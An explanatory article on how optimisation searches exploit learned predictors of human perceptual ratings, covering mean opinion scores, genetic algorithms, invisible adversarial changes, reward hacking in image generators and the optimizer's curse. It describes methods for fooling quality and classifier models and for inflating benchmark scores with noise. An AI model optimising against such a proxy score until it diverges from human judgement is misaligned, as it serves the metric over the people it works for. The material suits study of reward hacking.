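# How search exploits learned predictors of human perceptual ratings

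## What a rating predictor is and what counts as exploiting one

A rating predictor is a model that estimates how people would rate a stimulus, for example how clean a compressed photograph looks, how natural a synthetic voice sounds or how strongly a printed pattern seems to move. Running such a model costs far less than paying a panel of observers, so scientists and engineers often use one instead. Many also use a search procedure, such as a genetic algorithm, to look for the stimulus with the highest predicted rating. People often like what the search finds. The search has exploited the predictor when the predicted rating is excellent but people see noise, garish colour or nothing of interest. Researchers who build image generators call this reward hacking, and researchers who test image-quality models usually treat it as a kind of adversarial attack.

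Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 still patterns of concentric rings, some of which seem to rotate. The laboratory asks 20 observers to rate each pattern from 1 (no movement) to 7 (very strong movement), trains a neural network on the ratings, and then searches for the pattern with the highest predicted rating.

### How ratings become a mean opinion score

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes the usual rules for rating tests. For television pictures, ITU (2023) asks for at least 15 observers in most cases and asks that smaller studies be labelled informal. Observers first pass checks of visual acuity and colour vision. They then rate about five practice presentations, whose scores the experimenters discard. After that, they rate the test stimuli in random order, in sessions of at most half an hour. The counterpart for multimedia video is ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment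 methods for multimedia applications* (2026). Observers often give their ratings in words. Ma and Fang (2021), in *Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age*, describe the common version, in which "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" become 1 to 5.

The mean opinion score (MOS) of a stimulus is the average of its ratings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ from $N$ observers. The ITU wants a 95% confidence interval beside it, computed from the standard deviation $S$ of those ratings:

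$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad \text{interval} = \text{MOS} \pm 1.96\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If 20 observers give a ring pattern an average of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, the interval is 5.2 ± 0.48. Let $r(x)$ be the average that a very large group of such observers would give stimulus $x$. The MOS from 20 people estimates $r(x)$, and the interval indicates roughly how precise that estimate is.

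$r(x)$ depends on the experimental set-up as well as the stimulus. Observers spread their ratings over whatever range of stimuli they see, so a pattern that earns a 5 among weak patterns may earn a 3 among strong ones. For this reason, the ITU warns against interpreting most such scores in absolute terms. Engineers also use "MOS" for both the average of people's ratings and a model's estimate of that average, and ITU (2016) provides terminology to distinguish the two. Here $f(x)$ is the predicted rating, and only observers can supply $r(x)$.

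*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) reports gloss judgements collected online, which are a real counterpart to the ring patterns. The researchers rendered 3,888 images of shiny objects from 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints per combination. Observers judged gloss by moving a slider until a reference object looked as glossy as the test object, rather than by picking a number, and did so twice for each image. After quality checks, 295 observers remained, with at least three for each image. That is far below the ITU's fifteen, because the study divided its observers among many images. The judgements were still consistent, with a median correlation of 0.86 between one observer and the average of the others who saw the same set. For two of the image sets, the researchers also compared more than 20 online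 observers with 20 in a laboratory and found similar data.

### Fitting a predictor and judging it

To turn ratings into a predictor, the laboratory adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs lie close to the mean opinion scores of the training patterns, usually by least squares:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \left( f(x_i;\theta) - \text{MOS}_i \right)^2$$

*Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that least squares gives the most likely parameters if ratings scatter around the true value in a bell curve. Other predictors are formulas built by hand, such as the mean squared difference between the pixels of a distorted image and those of its original, which uses no ratings. Still others learn from votes between pairs of images. In a Bradley–Terry model, the common choice for votes, each image gets a score, and the difference between two scores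 determines the probability that people prefer one image to the other. For a predictor that learns from votes, the natural $r$ is the rate at which an image wins against others, and the reasoning below still applies.

Researchers usually test a predictor by correlating its scores with human ratings of stimuli left out of training. The laboratory might train on 1,600 patterns and keep 400 for testing. Pearson correlation measures how closely $f$ and the mean opinion scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none. Researchers often apply a smooth increasing curve to the predictor's scores first, because a model can rank images well even when its scores are not linearly related to the ratings. Spearman correlation measures only how closely the ranking by $f$ matches the ranking by mean opinion score. Duanmu and colleagues list Kendall's coefficient, which also compares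 rankings, as a third option.

The meaning of a correlation depends on which stimuli the researchers hold out of training. Morimoto and colleagues held out whole blocks of three shapes or three lighting environments, which is a harder test than a random split because the network must predict ratings for objects or lighting it has never seen. Their smallest network, with a single filter, reached an average correlation of 0.65 with observers' gloss judgements. Observers agree with one another only at about 0.85, so this is about three quarters of what any model could achieve.

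If the ring-pattern network's predictions were always two points too high, its Pearson correlation would not change, which is one reason to report the size of the errors too. ITU (2020) lists root-mean-square error and the outlier ratio, the share of stimuli with unusually large errors, alongside Pearson correlation. A single very large error barely changes any of these measures. Take 400 held-out patterns with a correlation of 0.90, where both $f$ and the ratings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Add one pattern with a predicted rating of 7 and a measured rating of 1, which is about as large as an error can get. The correlation falls to roughly 0.87. A reader would still call this a good predictor, and it is one for patterns like the 400. But a search that maximizes $f$ will return the added pattern, because its $f$ is the highest.

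### The definition

A stimulus $x$ exploits a predictor when a search that used $f$ found it, $f(x)$ is high, and $r(x)$, measured on observers, is low.

We judge whether a prediction is "high" and a rating is "low" by comparison with the held-out patterns. Suppose the held-out patterns with $f$ above 6 received ratings between 4.9 and 6.5. A search then finds a pattern with $f = 6.8$, and 20 new observers rate it 2.3 ± 0.5. That whole interval is below 4.9, so the pattern counts as an exploit. If the observers had rated it 5.0, it would not count, even though the prediction would be 1.8 points too high, because 5.0 is within the range for held-out patterns with high $f$.

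"Search" includes selecting from existing images as well as running a genetic algorithm. Scoring a million photographs and keeping the top ten is a search because $f$ determines which ones people see. But a search against a predictor need not exploit it. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned an image generator against several learned predictors at once, using a method designed to prevent reward hacking, and report that its images won nearly 80% of human comparisons. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a sensible way to check whether a search has exploited its predictor. After training a generator to raise a learned score, the researchers had professional annotators compare its images blind with the untuned generator's and mark each as better, the same or worse.

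Of these conditions, published work most often leaves out the measurement on human observers, because collecting people's ratings is slow and a second model is readily available. Ba and colleagues trained a generator for 400 steps to raise the score of CLIP, a model of how well an image matches a text. CLIP's score rose by 7.3%, while the scores of two predictors of human preference, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. These drops are good grounds for suspecting that people liked the images less, but they do not establish it, since HPS and HP are predictors too and HPS agreed with people's choices only 73% of the time on the datasets that the researchers used.

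### Three forms

Zhang and colleagues worked out a formula that contains two of the forms as settings of one dial. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, studied models that score an image without access to an undistorted original. Starting from an image $x_0$, they searched for the image $x$ that maximises

$$-D(x, x_0) + \lambda \left( f(x) - r(x_0) \right)^2$$

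where $D$ is a second model's estimate of how different the two images look, and $\lambda$ sets how much visible change the search may trade for a shift in the score.

With a small $\lambda$, the search yields an **invisible change**. The image looks the same, so $r$ does not change, but $f$ does. Because no formula for $D$ tracks human vision well enough, the researchers made images at many values of $\lambda$ and asked observers whether each looked identical to the original. They kept images that observers failed to tell from the original 75% of the time, and among these chose the one with the largest change in score. All four models they tested were vulnerable, including one built on hand-chosen statistics. Scores were easier to raise for poor images and easier to lower for good ones. Only raising the score yields an exploiting stimulus as defined above, though lowering it reveals the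 same weakness. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an earlier attack that computes a single noise pattern that raises the quality score of any image it is added to.

With $\lambda$ set to infinity, $D$ drops out and the search produces an **unconstrained stimulus**. Zhang and colleagues tried this to enhance photographs. With each of the four models, the resulting images had higher predicted quality but ugly, obvious distortions. In the ring-pattern laboratory, the result might be a field of fine speckle with $f = 6.9$ that observers describe as grey and perfectly still.

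**Over-optimisation** differs from the other two in that it develops gradually. At first the search is useful because $f$ and $r$ rise together, but later $f$ keeps rising while $r$ falls. For the ring patterns, $f$ and $r$ might be 5.5 and 5.3 after 50 generations of a genetic algorithm, 6.4 and 5.6 after 200, and 6.9 and 3.1 after 1,000. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a real case in image generators. Training against HPSv2, a learned preference score, kept raising the score, but at around step 160 the images began to collapse into heavily oversaturated colour. Stopping earlier would have left a usable generator. The end point of over-optimisation can look just like an unconstrained stimulus, so a researcher who sees only the final image cannot tell which of the two it is.

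### Failures that resemble exploitation

Every predictor makes ordinary errors, and most of them involve no search. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows for this. If the model already misjudges the starting photograph badly, the search can score well without changing a pixel. An error can also look adversarial and still be ordinary. *SCOOTER* (2025) had people judge images altered to fool an object classifier, and compared their judgements with standard quality measures. The measures gave their best overall marks to the attack whose alterations people found easiest to notice. Since the attack aimed at the classifier and never consulted the quality measures, this is a prediction error on strange material. (People there judged how well hidden the alterations were, which is also not quite the same question as quality.)

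Exploitation is a gap between $f(x)$ and $r(x)$, which is different from disagreement among observers, a spread of ratings around $r(x)$. If half the observers give a pattern 1 and half give it 7, then $r = 4$, and a predictor that outputs 4 is correct. Its output doesn't show that the observers disagreed, which a reader may want to know.

An object recogniser predicts a category rather than a human rating. *Sensory Optimization* (2019), for example, reproduces semi-abstract pictures by the artist Tom White that recognition networks label as a toilet or a house tick. An attack on a recogniser can add quite a lot of visible noise to a photograph of a dog, because it remains a photograph of a dog. If the photograph is being rated for quality, though, the same noise lowers its true rating. Zhang and colleagues show an image with changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, which leave its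 content intact but make its quality plainly worse.

Visual illusions are the easiest cases to confuse with exploitation, especially when the rating measures illusion strength. In an illusion, what the observer perceives differs from the physical facts. In Morimoto and colleagues' data, average gloss judgements correlated with the objects' true reflectance at only 0.52, although observers agreed well with one another. Networks trained on those judgements reproduced several known gloss illusions, such as the loss of apparent shine when the highlights on an object are rotated. A predictor that reproduces observers' illusions is working correctly. This also applies to the ring patterns, which appear to move but don't. If the search finds a pattern with $f = 6.5$ and observers rate it 6.3, it has found a strong illusion, not an exploit of the predictor. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive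 Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) used a genetic algorithm to evolve patterns intended to produce such illusions, then showed them to people.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the search returns a pattern with $f = 6.5$. Of 30 observers, ten see violent rotation and rate it 7, and twenty see nothing and rate it 1. The mean is 3.0 ± 1.0. By the definition this is an exploiting stimulus, because the laboratory trained the network to predict averages and the average is low. Yet the prediction is about right for a third of the observers. The ITU's screening rule would not remove these ten, because it rejects observers whose stray scores fall on both sides of the mean and keeps those who lean consistently one way. A second session would help show whether the same ten people see the rotation again. If they do, the laboratory has two populations, and it should report an $r$ for each and say which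 one the predictor exploits. If a different third sees it every time, the pattern is unstable and the mean of 3 is a fair summary, although in both cases the mean alone hides the split in the ratings.

The opposite difficulty arises when observers rate a pattern highly for a reason that the predictor does not use. Suppose a pattern has $f = 6.6$ and $r = 6.2$. Observers see rotation because the rings step through four shades of grey in a fixed order, but the predictor's output depends almost entirely on faint speckle between the rings. Because $r$ is high, the pattern is not an exploiting stimulus, and someone who only wants strong patterns can use it. The laboratory still has reason to worry, because if it shuffles the greys and keeps the speckle, $f$ may stay at 6.6 while $r$ drops to 2. The edited pattern would then be an exploiting stimulus, since the laboratory took $f$ into account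 when choosing the edit.

Networks pick up such cues from their training images. When Morimoto and colleagues rotated the colours of the lighting in their renderings and retrained the single-filter network, the colours of its filter rotated by about the same angle. They assumed, but did not test, that people's gloss judgements would stay the same. So a good fit to ratings does not show whether observers rely on the same colours as the network.

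### Who searches, and why

Vision scientists search for stimuli that make the predictor fail. Correlations above 0.9 for several rival models do little to show which of them works like human vision, and one stimulus on which the models disagree can be more informative than thousands on which they agree. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) used synthesised faces in this way to compare models of how different two faces look to people. Duanmu and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a model on all possible images, but that one counterexample can in principle refute it. Neuroscientists use similar tools on living cells instead of predictors. Xiao (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, paired an image generator with a genetic algorithm to find pictures that make a neuron fire.

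Engineers search for better products, and any exploitation is accidental. Someone who tunes a video codec or a speech synthesiser by trying settings and keeping the one with the best predicted score is running a search, perhaps unknowingly. With only six settings to try, there is little room to exploit the predictor. Builders of image generators let an optimiser adjust the generator itself, which leaves far more room, and they now take the problem seriously. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) trained one of its predictors on around 5 million votes between images from more than 100 generators, and still added a separate penalty for the reward hacking that its developers had observed.

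A last group gains directly from exploitation: entrants in benchmarks that rank image-processing methods by predicted quality. An entrant can raise a method's rank by adding the kind of universal noise pattern described above, without any improvement that a viewer could see. Trying many variants and submitting the one with the best score is a milder form of exploitation, and an entrant who does this may honestly believe that the pictures got better.

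## How a search climbs a predicted rating

A genetic algorithm builds each new batch of stimuli from the highest-scoring variants in the last batch, rather than trying unrelated variants and keeping the best. It needs only a way to write a stimulus as a list of numbers and a score for each stimulus. When the score is a predicted rating, the algorithm never uses the true rating, so the search continues unchanged after the two diverge.

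### The genetic algorithm, step by step

For the laboratory's ring patterns, a run could go as follows:

1. Choose an encoding, which is a list of numbers from which a program can draw a pattern. Twelve numbers might do: how many rings there are, how wide they are, the overall contrast and nine shades of grey.
2. Create a population of, say, 20 random lists.
3. Draw each pattern and compute its predicted rating $f$. This is its fitness.
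4. Select parents, favouring patterns with high fitness.
5. Recombine the parents. Each child takes some of its numbers from one parent and the rest from another.
6. Mutate the children by adding small random amounts to some of their numbers.
7. Go back to step 3 with the children as the new population. Stop after a fixed number of generations, or when the best $f$ no longer rises.

Versions of the algorithm differ most in how they select. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, describe one in which a stimulus survives with a probability proportional to its fitness. Xiao, whose algorithm looks for pictures that excite a neuron or a unit in a neural network, made the strength of selection adjustable. If $y_i$ is the fitness of member $i$, its chance of becoming a parent is

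$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{s\,(y_i - y_{\min})}{\sigma_y}\right)$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of fitness in the population and $s$ is the selectivity. With $s = 0$, every member has the same chance and the search wanders at random. With Xiao's default of $s = 2$, a member whose fitness is one standard deviation above another's is about seven times as likely to become a parent. Under either rule the best pattern can die out by bad luck, so many versions also copy the best few members into the next generation unchanged.

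### An example with one parameter

Suppose a pattern has a single adjustable number, its contrast $c$, which runs from 0 to 1. The laboratory has ratings only for patterns with $c$ up to 0.5. In that range the predictor learnt $f(c) = 1 + 6c$, which is exactly right. Above 0.5, let the illusion weaken as the contrast grows, so that the true rating is

$$r(c) = \begin{cases} 1 + 6c & \text{if } c \le 0.5 \\ 4 - 6(c - 0.5) & \text{if } c > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

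The best pattern that exists therefore has $c = 0.5$ and a rating of 4.

The laboratory runs a genetic algorithm with a population of four. Each generation keeps the two patterns with the highest $f$ and replaces the other two with children. A child starts at the average contrast of the two survivors, and a random mutation then moves it by up to 0.2 in either direction. The first population has contrasts of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The survivors are 0.30 and 0.40, with an average of 0.35, and mutations of +0.15 and −0.10 give children at 0.50 and 0.25. The run then continues:

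| Generation | Contrasts in the population | Highest $f$ | $r$ of that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The search finds the best possible pattern in generation 1, keeps it for two more generations and then drops it for patterns with a higher $f$. It ends with a pattern that observers would rate lower than any in the starting population. Most of the random draws here happen to point upwards. A run of downward draws would delay the climb but couldn't reverse it, because only a pattern with a higher $f$ can replace a survivor. The run scores 14 patterns in total.

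A search can end at the edge of the permitted range because of how the predictor is built. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem about layered networks in which every unit's output rises with its input, no layer has more units than the one before, and the weights between layers are non-degenerate. The output of such a network has no peak inside the permitted range of stimuli, so its maximum lies on the boundary. If the boundary is a cap on the stimulus's total power, the winning stimulus has the highest contrast that the cap allows. The theorem was meant for models of neurons, and many neurons do fire more as contrast rises. Modern rating predictors often break its conditions (for example, a common type of unit gives zero for every negative input), so their maximum can lie elsewhere. Still, when a search returns a stimulus with a setting at its limit, the laboratory has good reason to check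 it on people.

### What the settings change

The stopping rule matters most in the contrast example. Stopping when $f$ levels off, the natural choice, gives the worst result, $c = 1$. Stopping as soon as $f$ passes 5 gives the pattern from generation 3, with a rating of 2.5. Stopping after one generation would have given the best pattern, but no one could tell this from $f$ alone, because $f$ rises as smoothly after generation 1 as before it.

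Mutation size limits how fast the population can move. If mutations in the example never exceeded 0.02, the highest contrast after five generations would be 0.465 even if every draw were at its maximum, and the predictor is still right at that contrast. The limit only slows the search, so a longer run would still reach $c = 1$. When $f$ has several peaks, larger mutations also let a child land on a higher peak without passing through the lower values between.

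A larger population scores more stimuli per generation and covers more of the space. If the laboratory drew 1,000 contrasts at random between 0 and 1, the first generation would almost certainly include one above 0.99, so the search would find a stimulus that exploits the predictor before any selection. The number of stimuli scored is roughly the population size times the number of generations, and it gives a rough indication of how hard a search has optimized the predicted rating.

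Selection also reduces diversity. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) searched for images with high scores from learned predictors, using populations of 16 for up to 50 steps. The genetic algorithm CoSyNE began with widely spread scores, but the spread soon collapsed and later gains were small. SNES, an evolution strategy, draws each new generation from a bell-shaped distribution that it adjusts as it goes. It started more slowly, but kept a moderate spread throughout and went on improving. The paper used the spread of scores as a proxy for the variety of the images, but the proxy is rough because two very different images can have the same score. A varied final population is also useful to a laboratory that plans to test its results on people, because it supplies more than one kind of pattern to show them.

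The search works without careful tuning of any of these settings. When Xiao varied them one at a time, with 40 network units as targets, performance held up across wide ranges. It broke down only with a population of one, no selection or no mutation. Recombination was not essential.

### Pixels and pattern-producing networks

The encoding determines which stimuli a search can reach. If the laboratory's program could draw contrasts only up to 0.5, the search above would stop at $c = 0.5$, where $f = r = 4$. Researchers can set such limits deliberately as a safeguard, but most choose an encoding for other reasons and accept the limits that come with it.

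With a pixel encoding, the search can reach every image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers, and nearly all combinations of them look like television static. The search can instead evolve a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running the network over every position produces one image. Some of its units compute functions such as sines, which give repeating bands, or Gaussian curves, which give mirror symmetry. A single mutation can therefore change a whole image in an orderly way, which suits regular patterns like rings. EIGen, the program that produced the evolved motion illusions of 2021, uses this encoding.

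*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known comparison of the two encodings. Its target was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. The search used MAP-Elites, a variant of the genetic algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each iteration, it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the current best in any class where the network gives it higher confidence, so a mutated copy of a poor lizard image can become the best baseball image.

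Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. With the pixel encoding, the network's median confidence in the best image for each class was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The images looked like static. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. These images had bold, regular designs, and most didn't look like the object the network identified, but many contained a distinctive feature of it. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some copies of a repeated element usually lowered the confidence a little, so the images were repetitive partly because repetition raised the network's confidence. A simpler network that reads handwritten digits gave 99.99% confidence to meaningless images within 50 generations.

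These were not exploiting stimuli in the sense used here, because a classifier's confidence isn't a rating. AlexNet computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and turns it into a confidence by

$$\text{confidence}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's 1,000 confidences always add up to 1, and there is no option for "none of these". If all the raw scores fell by 50, every confidence would stay the same. An image gets 99% for baseball when its baseball score is about 11.5 above the others (assuming the others are equal), even if it looks little like a baseball. The confidence compares classes with one another, and nobody fitted it to observers' ratings of how much an image looks like a baseball.

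Later researchers showed these images to people, but asked for labels rather than ratings. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 observers 48 of the CPPN images, each with the network's label and a random one from the set. Observers picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When observers chose among all 48 labels at once, about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that two matches in 48 were enough to count as agreement, and that 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing by this method. In the same data, the average observer matched the network on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance.

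Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own tests on ten of the images, with four labels each. With random alternatives, observers chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared visible features with the image, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano included a table lamp and a lighter. On pixel-encoded digit images, observers were at chance. A few images, such as a chain-link fence, clearly looked like their label. So "unrecognisable" fits most of these images but not all, and observers seem to have got much of their above-chance score by ruling out objects with the wrong colour or shape.

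Pixel evolution did poorly in 2014 mostly because its search budget was small. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Against AlexNet, pixel evolution reached a median confidence of 25.9% with the original budget of about 8,000 images per class, close to the 2014 figure, and 99.9% with 50,000 per class. ViT-B/16, the most modern of the three, was the easiest to fool with pixels, at 95.1% on the original budget. For ResNet-50, median confidence was 28.7% on the original budget and 79.5% on the larger one, the lowest of the three at that budget.

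Gupta and colleagues also tried a far simpler search. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was at least 96.8% on all three networks, and the search had typically changed fewer than 4% of the pixels. This search has in effect a population of one, which failed in Xiao's tests. In Xiao's algorithm children always replace their parents, so a population of one gives it nothing to select between and it drifts at random. Gupta's search keeps the parent unless the child scores higher. Gupta and colleagues didn't test the images on observers, but people would be very unlikely to see a safety pin in coloured dots scattered on black.

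Teaching the network to recognise such images gave mixed results. After Nguyen and colleagues added their evolved images to AlexNet's training data as a 1,001st class and trained a new network, the network's median confidence in newly evolved CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same retraining did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds. When Gupta and colleagues added such a class to AlexNet, CPPN evolution still reached 84.0%, down from 90.8%. They retrained only the network's last layer, which may explain the smaller drop.

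### Generator codes and prompt embeddings

A search can adjust the input of an image generator, a list of numbers called a code, instead of editing the image directly. Xiao compared several such generators with a plain pixel encoding. The pixel encoding did about as well as the generators for units in an early layer of the target network, where units respond to simple features. For most later layers, the pixel encoding did poorly, while the generators built on high-level features all did well.

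A search that uses an image generator can produce images unlike ordinary pictures. In one of Xiao's runs, the best of more than 1.4 million photographs produced an activation of 40.55 in a unit of the network, while the genetic algorithm reached 72.42 after only 10,000 generated images. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the winning image had features that resembled loudspeakers but showed no realistic object. If the search had maximized a predicted rating instead, observers would have had to judge an image unlike any the predictor was fitted on.

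Jajal and colleagues searched the random noise from which a diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts. This noise is a long vector of independent Gaussian numbers. Nearly all such vectors have about the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere, and the generator learnt to work from points near that surface. Mutations can carry the noise away from it, which lowers picture quality and leaves the predictor scoring broken images. The noise stays close to the surface if the search recombines two parents by swapping individual numbers between them, or if it only rotates an initial noise vector.

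A search can also change the prompt embedding, the list of numbers a text-to-image model converts a prompt into before generating an image. Salvenmoser and Affenzeller (2025), in *Evolving the Embedding Space of Diffusion Models*, applied crossover and mutation to the embeddings of SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. They used the score from the LAION Aesthetic Predictor V2, which estimates how beautiful people find an image, as the fitness, and it rose significantly over the generations. This kind of search can reach embeddings that no written prompt would produce, whereas a genetic search over the prompt's tokens can only combine words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary.

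### Searching with gradients and without

Gradient ascent moves a stimulus in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. With step size $\eta$,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla f(x_t)$$

In the contrast example, the slope of $f$ is 6 everywhere. With $\eta = 0.05$, each step adds 0.3 to the contrast, so a pattern at 0.4 moves to 0.7 and then to 1.0. These two steps make the same progress as the genetic algorithm made in five generations. The true rating falls from 3.4 to 2.8 and then to 1.0.

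Computing a real predictor's slope requires its weights, and every operation between the stimulus and the score has to be differentiable. An evolutionary search needs only the scores, so it also works on a predictor behind a web service, on a measure with no usable slope, such as the size of a compressed file, and on a living neuron. Withholding a predictor's weights therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't protect the predictor. Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent as well as evolutionary search, and it produced a third kind of mostly unrecognisable image with 99.99% confidence.

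The best search method depends partly on noise. Xiao compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate the slope from scores alone. With exact scores, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse on the higher layers. With noise like a real neuron's added, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as both other methods on every layer tested. This advantage matters more when the scores come from neurons or observers than when they come from a predictor, which normally gives the same stimulus the same score every time.

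*Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration* (Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado, 2025) compares a gradient method with an evolutionary one on SDXL Turbo's prompt embeddings. The gradient method, Adam, is the standard optimiser for training neural networks. The evolutionary method, sep-CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the distribution's centre towards the best candidates and adjusts the spread of each coordinate separately. The full version, CMA-ES, also tracks how every pair of coordinates varies together, which takes too much computation with tens of thousands of coordinates.

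Both methods tried to maximise

$$F = a\,\hat{S}_{\text{aesthetic}} + b\,\hat{S}_{\text{CLIP}}$$

where the first term is the LAION aesthetic score and the second is CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt. The researchers scaled both to lie roughly between 0 and 1. (They give 15 as the divisor for the aesthetic score, but their fitness values for the runs on aesthetics alone fit a divisor of 10.) They took 36 prompts, three from each of 12 categories, and tried three weightings. sep-CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 20 images, and they cut Adam's runs to the same average time. The unoptimised images scored 5.75 for aesthetics and 0.278 for CLIPScore.

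| Goal | Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Prompts with the higher fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics only | Adam | 7.21 | 0.260 | 3 |
| | sep-CMA-ES | 8.01 | 0.231 | 33 |
| Equal weights | Adam | 6.13 | 0.308 | 0 |
| | sep-CMA-ES | 7.00 | 0.374 | 36 |
| Prompt match only | Adam | 5.70 | 0.333 | 2 |
| | sep-CMA-ES | 5.76 | 0.395 | 34 |

sep-CMA-ES also used less than half the graphics memory, 17.6 GB against 39.3 GB, because it computes no gradients. It took about 15 minutes per prompt, while the generator alone needs 0.3 seconds for an image.

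The title is stronger than the results justify. Both methods were still improving when the runs ended, and the researchers tuned each by hand, so the study shows only which one climbed faster in a quarter of an hour on one generator. Jajal and colleagues also found evolution ahead of a gradient method after 15 steps, with best scores of 1.61 and 0.71 on ImageReward, a predictor trained on people's comparisons of images. But the gradient method had a population of one while the others had 16, and even random sampling reached 1.41, so much of that gap probably comes from the number of images tried. They say that gradient methods win if given enough time.

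Pereira Neto and colleagues describe the sep-CMA-ES images in their SDXL Turbo study as richer in colour, shading and detail, and further from the original picture. When they optimised aesthetics alone, CLIPScore fell by 17%, which suggests that the images had drifted away from their prompts. No observers rated the images, so it is unknown whether people would find one with a predicted aesthetic score of 8.01 more beautiful than one with 5.75. The researchers acknowledge that such scores can be exploited, particularly for complex and abstract prompts, and leave human evaluation to future work.

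## Why a predictor that fits its test data fails under search

A test set measures a predictor's errors on typical stimuli, but the outcome of a search depends on its errors on the few stimuli with the highest predicted ratings. A test set contains hardly any of those, so a predictor can fail badly on them and still correlate highly with human ratings across the test set.

### Selection among ordinary stimuli

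Rescale $f$ and $r$ so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a large supply of stimuli. Suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho = 0.9$. The average true rating of stimuli with a given prediction is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid f] = \rho f = 0.9 f$$

and individual ratings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \approx 0.44$.

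The laboratory draws 10,000 stimuli at random and keeps the one with the highest $f$. The highest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, so the winner has an expected $r$ of 0.9 × 3.85, or about 3.47. The only problem is that the prediction is too high by 0.38 standard deviations. Observers would find the winner average only if its rating fell almost eight standard deviations below its expected value, which essentially never happens.

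A larger search widens the gap between $f$ and $r$, but it still finds a stimulus that people would like better. With a million draws, the winner's expected $f$ is 4.86 and its expected $r$ is 4.38, a gap of 0.49. Even with a correlation of only 0.5, the best of 10,000 draws would have an expected $r$ of 1.93 on these assumptions, which is better than about 97% of stimuli. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why a search returns something that people rate near the bottom of the scale.

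The assumptions are strong. The draws must be independent and come from the same supply as the test set. The normal distribution must also hold far into its tails, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, a pattern 3.85 standard deviations above the mean would have a rating of 8.6. The most important assumption is that errors are no larger among the top-scoring stimuli than elsewhere. This is very hard to check with test data, because a test set of 1,000 stimuli contains only one or two with $f$ above 3.

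### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between 3.85 and 3.47 the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the winning estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to win if its error is positive. If three options have the same true value and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's true value is 0.85 below its estimate on average. With 30 such options, the average gap is about 2.04.

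Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected its figures after finding a mistake in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

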